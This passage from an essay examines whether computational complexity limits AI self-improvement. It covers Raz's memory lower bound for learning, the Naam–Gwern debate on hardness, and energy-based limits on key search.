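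The ordinary method stores about n² bits of examples. Raz proved that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. For n = 10,000, the ordinary method needs 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. The threshold is half a megabyte, although a single example takes up little more than a kilobyte. Raz's theorem does not specify the constant in the exponent, but *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) states that at least 2^(n/25) examples are needed, which would be 2⁴⁰⁰ for n = 10,000.

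The idea of the proof is easiest to see for a learner whose memory always holds a set of equations about x. To reach any particular set of n/5 equations, the learner must many times receive a random example from the tiny fraction that brings it closer to that set. The probability of this is about 2 to the power of minus a constant times n², which is so small that its sum over every state of a memory below the threshold is still almost zero. Most of Raz's work went into showing that no other way of using the memory does much better.

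The theorem covers programs that rewrite themselves, because code that changes in response to the examples takes up memory. A learner with too little memory therefore cannot overcome the limit by improving itself, even though the data determine the answer and a machine with more memory would find it easily. The theorem applies only if the learner sees each example once. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes how the limit weakens when the learner can revisit the same examples. With about n^(log n) passes, memory proportional to n is enough.

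More memory also removes the obstacle. A computer with a terabyte of memory falls below Raz's threshold only when n exceeds 14 million. The noisy version of the problem may remain hard even for a learner with ample memory, although nobody has proved this.

### The case that hardness limits matter little

The technologist Ramez Naam used complexity to argue against runaway self-improvement. Suppose designing a mind of intelligence I takes work proportional to I², and a mind can do work in proportion to its intelligence. A mind of intelligence 2 can then design one of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is only about 70% of its own, so improvement would die out.

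*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies that such a mind could copy itself and so gain 100% with almost no effort. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computation for each step. If a system can obtain more, steeply rising computational requirements make each doubling of intelligence harder but don't prevent it.

Gwern's broader objection is that hardness results usually concern exact answers to the worst cases as problems grow without limit. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard. Yet programs have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. General versions of chess and Go are at least as hard, but machines play the standard games better than any person. Constant factors matter too, since two systems facing the same growth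 in difficulty can differ a thousandfold in speed.

Small advantages can also add up. Gwern uses chess ratings to calculate that the program Komodo would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If we treat that as a 94% chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Similarly, a system that solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals might win almost every contest that depends on many such problems. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" of people.

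A LessWrong commenter thought *Complexity no bar to AI* went too far, arguing that complexity is still a decent guide to what is difficult if one considers approximate answers to average cases. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, goes further and treats hardness as a sounder basis for judging what AI can do than "intelligence", which has no technical definition.

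Gwern's objection is strong against arguments from NP-hardness, but most of it does not apply to one-way functions, which are by definition hard to invert on typical inputs, even with randomised methods. Approximation does not help much either, because no efficient method can guess Goldreich and Levin's hard-core bits even slightly better than chance. However, these functions have no clear connection to anything a system needs in order to improve. Unlike ciphers, which people design to leave no clues, problems such as protein folding and chip layout were not designed to defeat a solver. Some natural problems may be just as hard, but a cipher's strength is no evidence of that.

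### Attempts at a numerical ceiling

A limit on self-improvement based on computational hardness would need a proven minimum time for some task, a proof that improvement requires that task, and a cap on the computing power a system can obtain. The minimum times proven so far are very low. Raz wrote in 2016 that for problems such as propositional satisfiability, nobody had proven that the running time for an input of length n must grow even as fast as n², no matter how little memory the program is allowed. For a million-bit input, n² is a trillion steps, which takes about 17 minutes on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

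Recent attempts to set limits have started elsewhere. Zenil and colleagues start from the conservation of information. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use power, memory and bandwidth. They model capability I as growing at a rate of at least a × Iᵖ. If p is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite within a time of

I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)),

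where I₀ is the starting level. With I₀ = 1, p = 2 and a = 0.5 per year, that is two years. If growth is no faster than a × Iᵖ with p at most 1, it can continue forever but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from records of past progress, and they acknowledge that the results depend on how one measures capability.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, combined with a hardness assumption, puts a numerical limit on running time. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a data centre with a gigawatt of power can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Suppose that a cipher with a 256-bit key has no weakness, and that a conventional computer erases at least one bit for each key it tries. Searching all the keys would then take the data centre at least about 10⁴⁰ years. With a million times more power, it could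 search keys only 20 bits longer in the same time. This limit holds for any program on such hardware, including one that wrote itself. But it applies only to breaking that cipher, and nobody has shown that a system must break ciphers to become more capable.
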